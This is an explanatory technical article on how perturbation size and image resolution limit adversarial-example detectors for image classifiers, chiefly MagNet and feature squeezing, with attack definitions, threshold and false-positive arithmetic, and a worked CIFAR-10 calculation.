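# How perturbation size and image resolution limit adversarial detectors based on denoising, squeezing and reconstruction

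## What is an adversarial detector, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial detector is a program that checks the inputs to a machine-learning classifier and flags any that show signs of being altered to fool it. Most work on detectors concerns images. An image classifier assigns a grid of pixel values to one class from a fixed list, and changes too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong class. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to stop altered images before anyone relies on the classifier's answer.

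One family of detectors makes a cleaned copy of each image, for instance by smoothing away noise or discarding fine detail, and measures how much the pixels or the classifier's predictions have changed. The two best-known examples are MagNet (*MagNet*, 2017) and feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, *Feature Squeezing*, 2017). How well these detectors work depends on the size of the adversarial perturbation and the number of pixels in the image.

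### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

A neural-network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. For the classes cat, dog and fox, an output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) is read as a 90% probability of cat. The label is the class with the largest value, so the probabilities can change a lot without changing the label. For example, an output of (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) is still labelled cat.

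An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda correctly but labelled the altered copy a gibbon, with high confidence. The change to the pixel values was equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016).

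The perturbation, δ = x′ − x, is the difference between the altered image x′ and the original x, with one entry for every pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and most papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 2/255, or about 0.008, is two brightness levels. The smallest change an 8-bit file can hold is one level, or about 0.004.

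Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, which is a single number, and four norms are in common use. Suppose an image has four grey pixels. One attacker changes every pixel by two levels, and another changes a single pixel by four levels.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (2, −2, 2, −2) | δ = (0, 4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | 4 | 4 |
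| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 8 | 4 |
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 4 | 1 |

The two perturbations have equal length in L2, but the single-pixel change is larger in L∞ and smaller in L1 and L0. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore incomplete without naming the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, decline to say which norm is best because none matches human perception perfectly. Conventions for L0 also vary slightly. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once if any of the three differs, while Xu and colleagues report L0 as a fraction of the image's pixels.

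### How attacks choose the size

Attack algorithms fall into two families by how they handle the size of δ. A fixed-budget attack may use any perturbation up to a set limit ε (epsilon) in a stated norm, usually L∞. A minimum-norm attack has no set limit and searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It relies on the loss J, the measure of error that training drives down. FGSM computes how J responds to each pixel value and then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

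δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), where y is the correct label.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats this in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, BIM clips it back to within ε. In their experiments, each step changed a pixel by one brightness level.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in nearly the same way but starts from a random point within the allowed region, and attackers often run it many times from different starts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD within the same ε.

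DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, so that the shortest step to the nearest class boundary is easy to calculate, and takes that step. Because real networks are not linear, it repeats the process until the label changes. A final 2% overshoot pushes the image across the boundary.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, CW, turns the search into an optimisation problem. It looks for the δ that minimises

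‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where the first term is the size of the perturbation and f is a penalty that stays above zero until the classifier chooses the class the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still produces a success. They built separate versions for L0, L2 and L∞.

Minimum-norm attacks usually give smaller perturbations because they minimise size directly. FGSM moves values by the full ε even where half of that would have changed the label, whereas DeepFool stops just past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks' perturbations in L2, relative to the L2 norm of the image, and found DeepFool's about five times smaller than FGSM's on small images and at least ten times smaller on ImageNet photographs. The average sizes that Xu and colleagues recorded, on the 0-to-1 scale, are also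 smaller for minimum-norm attacks in L2, but not in L∞. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny colour pictures, and the CW row is for the L2 version of that attack, with the next class in the list as the target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ | ImageNet, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 0.008 | 3.009 |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 0.004 | 1.406 |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 0.027 | 0.726 |
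| CW | 0.034 | 0.288 | 0.019 | 0.666 |

DeepFool and CW produce the smallest perturbations in L2, the norm they minimise, but their largest change to any single pixel is bigger than FGSM's. This is because they concentrate the change where it has the most effect, whereas FGSM spreads it evenly across the image.

The gap between the families also depends heavily on the choice of ε. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM and its iterative version produced any wrong label. On ImageNet, both attacks averaged an L∞ perturbation of 0.004, or one brightness level, the same as Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack. FGSM perturbations are therefore not necessarily large, and their size depends on the ε that a study used.

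CW has a further setting that matters for detectors, its confidence κ (kappa). The penalty f is

f(x′) = max( largest other logit − target logit, −κ ).

At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest of the other logits, so the attack ends with an image that the classifier only just gets wrong. At κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until the target logit leads by 5, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up under softmax (e⁵ ≈ 148). Reaching this larger margin generally takes a larger perturbation.

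Attackers accept this drawback because high-confidence examples are more likely to fool a second classifier that they cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner tested this on handwritten digits with two separately trained networks. The share of examples that transferred from one network to the other rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, and was close to 100% at 20. A detection rate "against CW" can therefore refer to images that barely fool the classifier or to images that it misclassifies with high confidence, and a detector may perform very differently on the two.

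### From a score to an alarm

A detector of this family computes a single number for each image, its score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, define them as follows:

- The detection rate is the number of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags, divided by the number of all successful adversarial examples.
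- The false positive rate is the number of clean images that the detector flags, divided by the number of all clean images.

An altered image counts as successful only if the classifier mislabels it, which can leave few images for measuring the detection rate. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images with each method, and FGSM succeeded on only 46% of the handwritten digits. They set half of the images aside to choose the threshold, which left about two dozen successes, so a single image changes that detection rate by about four percentage points.

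The operator usually chooses the threshold using only clean images, by setting a maximum false positive rate, scoring a batch of clean images, and picking a threshold that only that share of them exceeds. With 1,000 clean images and a limit of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 50th-highest score. The detection rate is then the share of adversarial examples that score above the threshold. Xu and colleagues used a 5% limit and measured both rates on the half of the images not used to set the threshold.

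Moving the threshold to catch more adversarial examples also flags more clean images by mistake. The counts below are invented to illustrate this for a detector that scores 1,000 clean images and 100 successful adversarial examples.

| Threshold | Clean images flagged | False positive rate | Adversarial examples flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
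| 0.3 | 200 | 20% | 96 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5% | 85 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.5% | 52 | 52% |

All four rows describe the same detector, so a paper could accurately report its detection rate as 52%, 85%, 96% or 100%. A detector can reach 100% without any ability to recognise an attack, by flagging every input. Detection rates from two detectors are therefore comparable only at the same false positive rate.

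Even a 5% false positive rate is high in practice, because nearly all the images a deployed system receives are clean. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images are adversarial. At the 0.8 threshold, the detector catches 85 attacks but also flags about 5,000 clean images, so roughly one alarm in 60 is real. At the 1.5 threshold, it catches only 52 attacks, but about one alarm in 11 is real. Xu and colleagues give the imbalance between clean and adversarial images as their reason for fixing the false positive rate first, instead of choosing the threshold with the best overall accuracy.

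Their experiments also show how the limit on false alarms can make a detector almost useless. One version, tested on CIFAR-10, reduced every colour channel to a single bit, which damaged clean pictures so badly that many of them scored close to the maximum of 2. Keeping the false positive rate under 5% then required a threshold of 1.9997, at which the detector caught 1.3% of the successful attacks. A detector can therefore miss an attack either because the attack scores low or because clean images score high.

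### The image sets and the attacker's knowledge

Most published tests use one or more of four image sets. The last column gives the number of entries in δ, which is one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel for colour images.

| Image set | Contents | Size in pixels | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28×28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures in 10 classes | 32×32 | 3,072 |
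| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced colour photographs | 64×64 | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs in 1,000 classes | usually 224×224 | 150,528 |

ImageNet photographs vary in size, so researchers rescale them to suit the classifier. Xu and colleagues used 224×224 pixels. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, which takes 299×299 images, with 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The L1 and L2 norms add up changes over all the values, so a figure in either norm is hard to interpret without the image size. MNIST also differs from the other datasets in content. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that people can still read the digits after changes that would ruin a photograph. Studies therefore allow far larger perturbations on MNIST, often an L∞ of around 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.03 or less for most attacks on colour images.

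A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. "White-box attack" usually means that the attacker has full access to the classifier, but leaves open whether the attacker also knows of the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore distinguish attackers with no knowledge, limited knowledge and perfect knowledge of the detector. Most reported figures assume no knowledge, including the main results for feature squeezing and MagNet. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet is less effective against perturbations built to be small in L1, even when the attacker is unaware of it. Attackers who know of a detector generally do better against it than these figures suggest.

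## How do MagNet and feature squeezing decide that an image is adversarial?

MagNet and feature squeezing both make a cleaned copy of the image, though in different ways, and compare it with the original. A pixel-difference detector subtracts the cleaned copy from the image and flags the image if the residual (the pixel-by-pixel difference) is large. A prediction-change detector runs the classifier on both versions and flags the image if the outputs differ. MagNet includes both types of detector, while feature squeezing uses only prediction changes.

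Both methods are still reference points. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes feature squeezing as one of the best-established detectors that filter the input. Li and Shoukry's *KoALA* (2025) lists both methods among the detectors that rely on statistical traces of an attack.

### MagNet's first detector: change in pixels

MagNet's cleaned copy comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the image into an internal representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into an image. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, who designed MagNet, trained the autoencoder only on clean images. They assumed that natural images of a given kind occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. The autoencoder should therefore reproduce images from this region well and other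 images badly, so the difference between an image and its copy gives a rough measure of how far the image lies from the region.

Training minimises the mean squared error between each clean image x and its reconstruction ae(x). The detector's score for a new image is then

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ, with p = 1 or 2.

The choice of norm affects which residuals score highest. For example, a residual of 0.01 at each of 100 pixel values has an L1 norm of 1.0 and an L2 norm of 0.1, while a residual of 0.5 at a single value has a norm of 0.5 under both. An L1 detector therefore scores the first residual higher, and an L2 detector scores the second higher. Meng and Chen found that one detector of each kind was enough to cover both cases.

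The threshold comes from clean images that played no part in training, 5,000 of them for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The operator sets a maximum false positive rate and takes the lowest threshold that respects it. (*MagNet* has "highest" at this point, which must be a slip, because raising a threshold can only reduce the number of false alarms. The same passage recommends keeping the threshold as low as possible.)

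Huawei (2019) published working code for both MagNet detectors that follows this rule, but at its default false-alarm limit of 1% the code needs at least 100 clean images. With fewer, the permitted number of false alarms rounds down to zero, and the code then picks the lowest score as the threshold, so the detector flags nearly everything. The code also scores images by the mean squared difference instead of a norm. For images of a fixed size, this ranks them exactly as the L2 norm does, so the alarms are the same.

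The autoencoders are small. Meng and Chen used two designs for MNIST. The one they paired with the L1 norm halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of pixels (pooling) and later enlarges it again. The one they paired with the L2 norm has no pooling.

For CIFAR-10 they used a single design with three convolutional layers and no pooling. Each layer slides 3×3 filters across the image, so after three layers every output pixel depends on a patch of at most 7×7 input pixels. With three filters per layer, the whole network has about 250 adjustable numbers. (The paper lists only one filter in the last layer, but a colour image needs three.)

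Without pooling, the internal representation can be as large as the image, so the network can learn to copy its input. A perfect copier would be useless as a detector because its error would be zero for every image. Meng and Chen therefore trained the CIFAR-10 network as a denoising autoencoder. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, or about six brightness levels out of 255, to the training images and trained the network to recover the clean originals. Copying the input no longer minimizes the training error because a copy would keep the noise.

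### MagNet's second detector: change in predictions

The pixel-difference detector can miss adversarial images because their reconstruction error is sometimes small. Wiyatno and colleagues write in their review that measuring this error alone works only when the perturbation is large. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's outputs for an adversarial image and its reconstruction could differ greatly even when the pixels barely did, so they built a second detector that compares those outputs.

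Let f(x) be the classifier's softmax output for the image and f(ae(x)) its output for the reconstruction. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Writing P and Q for the two outputs and M for their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ).

With natural logarithms, the score runs from 0 for identical outputs to about 0.69 for outputs with no class in common. Suppose the classifier gives (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for an image and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for its reconstruction. The average is (0.50, 0.46, 0.04), and the divergence is 0.38.

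This calculation runs into trouble when the classifier is very confident. If one logit is far above the rest, softmax gives that class a probability of almost exactly 1. The same often happens with the reconstruction, so the two outputs look identical even if the logits have moved a long way. Meng and Chen's remedy was to divide all the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

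softmax(l)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T).

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. In the invented cases below, the "lead" is the higher logit minus the lower one, and the same class has the higher logit before and after reconstruction.

| Lead in the image | Lead in the reconstruction | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 | Score at T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.050 | 0.007 |
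| 100 | 30 | almost 0 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

At T = 1, the detector misses a large loss of confidence in both cases. The score is highest at T = 10 in the first case and at T = 40 in the second. Scores for clean images also change with temperature, so each temperature needs its own threshold, and a higher score does not guarantee better detection. Still, the pattern matches Meng and Chen's results with the CW attack on CIFAR-10, where the lower temperature worked better on low-confidence adversarial examples and the higher one on high-confidence examples. They ran detectors at both temperatures side by side.

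This second detector needs the classifier's output but not its internals, and the autoencoder is trained without the classifier. But the threshold depends on the classifier, so an operator who replaces the classifier has to set the threshold again.

### The reformer, and MagNet from start to finish

MagNet's last component, the reformer, is also an autoencoder. If no detector flags the image, MagNet discards the original and classifies the reformer's reconstruction. The reconstruction is meant to remove a small perturbation and restore the correct label. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise for the same purpose, but noise alters clean and adversarial images alike. An autoencoder should leave clean images almost unchanged.

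For CIFAR-10, the full procedure for a new image x is:

1. Compute the reconstruction ae(x).
2. Compute the L1 norm of x − ae(x). Reject the image if this exceeds a threshold set for 0.5% false positives.
3. Run the classifier on x and ae(x), and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence at T = 10 and again at T = 40. Reject the image if either score exceeds its own threshold, set for 1% false positives.
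4. Otherwise, return the classifier's label for ae(x).

Any one detector can reject an image, so the detectors' false positives add up, except where they flag the same clean images. With the three limits on false positives, the detectors together reject at most 2.5% of the clean images used to set the thresholds.

The MNIST version of MagNet omits step 3, the prediction-change detector, so the MNIST results can't be used to judge how well that detector works. This version uses only the two pixel-difference detectors, each limited to 0.1% false positives, followed by the reformer.

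Meng and Chen count an adversarial example as handled if a detector rejects it or if the classifier correctly labels the reformer's reconstruction of it. MagNet's published percentages are therefore not detection rates in the sense used for feature squeezing, and a percentage can be high even when a detector misses most of the attacks. This can happen because MagNet assigns large perturbations to the detectors and small ones to the reformer.

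Meng and Chen expected an attacker who knew the autoencoder to defeat it, since the autoencoder and classifier together form one larger network that the attacker can attack in the usual way. Their proposed remedy was to train several autoencoders and choose one at random for each use. To make the autoencoders differ, they trained them together with a loss that rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises similarity:

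L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all reconstructions),

where MSE is the mean squared error and α controls how strongly the training pushes the autoencoders apart. They tried this with eight autoencoders and α = 0.2, but only for the reformer. They had removed the detectors for that test because the CW attack could not handle several separate networks at once.

### Feature squeezing: three ways to remove detail

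Feature squeezing uses fixed image operations, called squeezers, instead of a trained autoencoder. Xu and colleagues reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. A squeezer removes some of this detail, so that many slightly different images become identical. The method works only if squeezing undoes the effect of an adversarial perturbation while leaving the classifier's output for clean images almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested three types of squeezer.

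**Reducing colour depth.** To reduce a value v between 0 and 1 to i bits, the squeezer computes

round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

Rounding pixels to 5 bits leaves 32 possible values, spaced about eight brightness levels apart on the usual 255-level scale. Levels 100 and 102 both round to 99, so a perturbation that raises a pixel from 100 to 102 disappears. But if an attacker raises a pixel from 102 to 104, it rounds to 107 instead of 99, and the two-level change grows to eight. If pixel values are evenly spread, a two-level change crosses a rounding boundary for about one value in four.

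Squeezing to one bit rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. This suits MNIST's digits, which are nearly black and white. A change of 0.3 doesn't alter the squeezed value of a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. But on colour images, the same setting reduces nearly 17 million possible colours to eight.

**Median smoothing** slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. In the 2×2 version, the pixel being replaced sits at the lower right. Four values have two middle ones, and Xu and colleagues take the larger. If the window holds 10, 12, 11 and 255, with 255 at the lower right, the middle values are 11 and 12, so the 255 becomes 12. At the image's borders, they fill the window by mirroring the image along its edge. Median smoothing removes isolated extreme pixels, which rounding leaves largely intact,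 and keeps edges fairly sharp. This makes it well suited to countering attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount.

The **non-local means** squeezer searches beyond a pixel's immediate neighbours for patches that resemble the one around it, then averages them. If the noise averages zero, much of it cancels out. The setting "11-3-4" means an 11×11 search area, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 4. Xu and colleagues did not use this squeezer on MNIST because digits contain too few similar patches.

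### From squeezed copies to an alarm

Let g(x) be the classifier's softmax output for image x. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between the outputs for the original and squeezed images:

score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁.

The probabilities in each output add up to 1, so the score ranges from 0 to 2. It reaches 2 when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 before squeezing and a different class a probability of 1 afterwards. For the two outputs used in the MagNet example, (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), the score is 0.80 + 0.78 + 0.02 = 1.60.

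The score can rise even when the label stays the same. For example, if squeezing moves the output from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), the score is 0.70. Some related detectors discard this information. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) describes one that filters the image with a discrete cosine transform, which breaks it into coarse and fine patterns, and then compares only the labels. Xu and colleagues used no temperature and chose the L1 distance as a natural measure that worked well, but left open whether another would work better.

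Different squeezers undo different perturbations, and the operator does not know which attack to expect. Feature squeezing therefore applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score:

joint score = max(score₁, score₂, …).

Suppose three squeezers give an image scores of 0.10, 1.45 and 0.60. The joint score is the maximum, 1.45, and the image is flagged if that exceeds the threshold. The drawback is that a clean image's score also comes from whichever squeezer damages it most, which raises the threshold.

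An operator can set up and run the detector as follows:

1. Choose the squeezers.
2. For each image in a clean batch, run the classifier on the original and on every squeezed copy, and record the joint score.
3. Set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images exceed it.
4. For a new image, compute the joint score in the same way and flag the image if it exceeds the threshold.

Feature squeezing with three squeezers runs the classifier four times on each image. The method has so few settings that the example command in EvadeML-Zoo, the code Xu and colleagues released, specifies the whole detector with a list of squeezers, a distance measure and a false positive rate.

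The configurations that performed best in their tests, with the false positive rates measured on images not used to set the threshold, were:

| Image set | Squeezers | Threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2×2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2×2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 8.33% |

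The thresholds depend on how much squeezing changes the model's output on clean images. For clean digits the output barely changes, so even a tiny change is suspicious. For some clean colour images it changes so much that an adversarial image must score above 1.1 to be detected. On ImageNet, the 5% false-positive target also did not hold on new images.

Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples, but Xu and colleagues used them to choose the squeezers. They tried several combinations and reported the one that detected their attacks best overall. A defender facing a new attack could not test combinations against it in advance, so the published configurations may look somewhat better than the defender's first choice would.

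### Two quantities that can disagree

Xu and colleagues note that Meng and Chen independently had the idea of comparing predictions before and after filtering, and see MagNet's trained autoencoder as the biggest difference between the two methods. Their comparison of the methods concerns MagNet's second detector. The first detector measures pixel differences, which feature squeezing never does. Squeezing may change the pixels a great deal, but the score depends only on how the classifier's output changes.

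Reducing an MNIST digit to 1 bit per pixel, for example, moves every grey pixel to black or white, in some cases by almost half the brightness range. Yet the score with this squeezer was below 0.0005 for 95% of clean digits. A detector that measured the residual would have recorded a considerable change in many of these images.

Conversely, an adversarial image that sits just across a class boundary may return to the correct class after only a slight change to its pixels. The prediction score is then high, while the residual stays within the range of clean images. A pixel-difference score also does not depend on the classifier, so an image gets the same score whether or not it fools the classifier.

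Summaries of the field often don't distinguish between MagNet's detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists MagNet under autoencoder-based reconstruction and feature squeezing under prediction differences. That is accurate for feature squeezing but omits the prediction-change detector that MagNet used on CIFAR-10. A result for "MagNet" is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which of its detectors were running and whether the reformer was included.

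| Detector | Cleaned copy | Quantity compared | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, reconstruction error | Autoencoder output | Pixels: L1 or L2 norm of the residual | Clean images, for the autoencoder and the threshold |
| MagNet, probability divergence | Autoencoder output | Predictions: Jensen–Shannon divergence, with softmax temperature | Clean images, for the autoencoder and the threshold |
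| Feature squeezing | Image after rounding, median smoothing or non-local means | Predictions: largest L1 distance over the squeezers | Clean images, for the threshold only |

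## Why does a small perturbation disappear in the reconstruction residual?

Even clean images have residuals, because no cleaned copy matches its original exactly, so a pixel-difference detector has to pick out the extra amount that a perturbation adds. It can miss this amount if clean residuals vary so much from image to image that the addition isn't noticeable, or if the cleaned copy still contains the perturbation, which then cancels out in the subtraction.

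### What a perturbation adds to the residual

Let T be the operation that makes the cleaned copy. The residual of a clean image is r(x) = x − T(x), and the residual of the altered image is

r(x + δ) = x + δ − T(x + δ).

If T is smooth and δ is small, T(x + δ) is close to T(x) + Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of T at x, a table of numbers that gives the rate at which each output value changes with each input value. Substituting this into the line above gives

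r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + (I − J)δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is. Jδ is the part of the perturbation that survives in the cleaned copy, and (I − J)δ is the part that T removes. Only the removed part appears in the residual. If T removes the perturbation completely, Jδ is zero and the whole of δ shows up. If T reproduces it faithfully, Jδ equals δ and nothing shows up.

The squared error is then

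‖r(x + δ)‖² ≈ ‖r(x)‖² + 2 r(x)·(I − J)δ + ‖(I − J)δ‖².

The middle term is positive if the removed part of δ points the same way as the existing residual and negative if it points the opposite way. When δ is unrelated to r(x), this term averages to zero, and the squared error rises by about ‖(I − J)δ‖². This rise scales with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving the perturbation cuts the rise to a quarter.

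Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, break down the residuals of denoising networks in much the same way. Their networks use units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. They warn that this linear description holds only very close to a given image, since even a small change can switch units on or off. MagNet's autoencoders use smooth sigmoid units, so the formula is only approximate for them and gets less accurate as δ grows. It doesn't work at all for squeezers that round pixel values, because a tiny change has either no effect or a sudden large one.

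### Clean images have very different residuals

The squared error of a clean image depends heavily on what the picture shows, so a tiny rise is not enough to reveal an attack. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images, reports that autoencoders reproduce plain areas more accurately than complex ones, and that the error for real images rises with their complexity. A perturbed picture of a clear sky can therefore have a smaller residual than an untouched picture of foliage.

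*ARES* (2022) found that reconstruction error varies widely even among handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits reproduced the 1s with much less error than most of the others. A test image's error also tended to be higher when the training images most like it, its neighbours, had higher errors. An error of 0.1 would be suspicious in an image whose neighbours average 0.02, but ordinary in one whose neighbours average 0.06. MagNet applies one threshold to all images, which must be high enough for those that are hardest to reconstruct. Images that are easy to reconstruct can therefore change a lot without being flagged.

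*DAFAR* (2021), another detector based on reconstruction error, had the same problem. Stronger attacks moved the errors of adversarial images further from those of clean images, but no fixed threshold separated the two groups perfectly, and they overlapped most when the attacks were weak.

### A faithful autoencoder also copies the perturbation

How much of δ an autoencoder copies depends on the direction of δ. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, describe two opposing pressures in training. The autoencoder has to reproduce the differences between real images, which keeps J close to 1 along the directions in which real images vary. Regularisation, such as adding noise to the training images, makes the output less sensitive to the input, which pushes J towards 0 in the other directions. The autoencoder will therefore copy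 most of a perturbation that resembles a natural difference between images, such as a slight change in shading.

For an ideal denoising autoencoder trained with weak Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, their results give

J ≈ I + σ²H,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(x), and p is the probability density of clean images. So I − J is about −σ²H, which shrinks to nothing as the training noise does. This makes sense, because if the inputs contain no noise, the best reconstruction is the input itself.

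If clean images vary along some direction with a normal distribution of standard deviation s, an ideal denoiser for noise level σ copies a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of any change in that direction into its output. The table uses σ = 0.025, the noise level Meng and Chen used to train MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder.

| Natural variation s | Share of the change copied | Share left in the residual | Share of squared length left |
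|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |

These figures only indicate the pattern, because MagNet's three-layer network is not an ideal denoiser. A perturbation stays almost entirely in the residual if clean images hardly vary along its direction, and almost vanishes from the residual if they vary widely along it.

Mohan and colleagues also found that their denoising networks keep a limited set of image features and discard everything else. The number of features kept is roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is now the noise in the image being cleaned, so the networks preserve more detail when the image contains less noise. Mohan and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, but an image with a faint perturbation looks almost noise-free. A network of this kind would probably keep most of its fine detail, including the perturbation,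 which would make detection harder.

In the worst case, the autoencoder copies its entire input, including the perturbation. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) notes that this can happen when the narrowest layer has at least as many values as the input. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder has 3,072 values per layer, the same number as its input, and relies on the noise added during training to prevent such copying.

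*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much that protection matters on medical scans, using AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). An autoencoder with neither corrupted training inputs nor a bottleneck (a limit on how much information passes through it) copied its input and averaged 0.590. Corrupting the training inputs alone raised the average to 0.797, a bottleneck alone raised it to 0.805, and both together raised it to 0.828. The bottleneck helped most when the abnormalities looked least like the corruption used in training. This could be a problem for MagNet, which trains on random noise, because adversarial perturbations are not random.

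An autoencoder may not need a bottleneck to detect anomalies. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) trained autoencoders on CIFAR images and tested whether they could pick out photographs of house numbers. The best design without a bottleneck reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.696 for the best design with one. So an autoencoder that could in principle copy everything doesn't necessarily learn to. But house numbers look completely different from the training images, whereas an adversarial image may differ from a clean one by only a brightness level or two. An autoencoder that reproduces house numbers badly can still copy a change that small.

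### A worked example at CIFAR-10 size

The following model is illustrative. Its clean residual and its spread are round numbers chosen for the calculation, not measurements of MagNet. It assumes:

- an image of 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10;
- a clean residual of 2 brightness levels out of 255, as a root mean square (RMS) over the values;
- squared errors that follow a normal distribution across clean images, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean;
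- a threshold set for 1% false positives;
- a T that removes δ entirely, which is the best case for the detector.

For the perturbation, take an L2 norm of 0.288, the average that Xu and colleagues recorded for the CW attack on CIFAR-10. The calculation has five steps:

1. On the 0-to-1 scale, 2 levels are 2/255 = 0.00784. Squaring this and multiplying by 3,072 gives a mean squared error, summed over the image, of 0.189.
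2. The standard deviation is 20% of that, or 0.0378.
3. A normal distribution exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the threshold is 0.189 + 2.33 × 0.0378 = 0.277.
4. The perturbation adds 0.288² = 0.083, or 2.19 standard deviations, which brings the average altered image to 0.272.
5. This is 0.13 standard deviations below the threshold. A normal distribution exceeds its mean by more than that about 45% of the time, so the detector flags about 45% of the altered images.

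In brightness levels, the perturbation has an RMS of 1.3, but it raises the RMS residual only from 2.0 to 2.4, because the squares add and not the values themselves. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| L2 norm of δ | Corresponds to | Rise, in standard deviations | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | Half the CW average | 0.55 | 4% |
| 0.235 | DeepFool average | 1.46 | 19% |
| 0.288 | CW average | 2.19 | 45% |
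| 0.368 | BIM average | 3.58 | 90% |
| 0.576 | Double the CW average | 8.78 | Nearly 100% |

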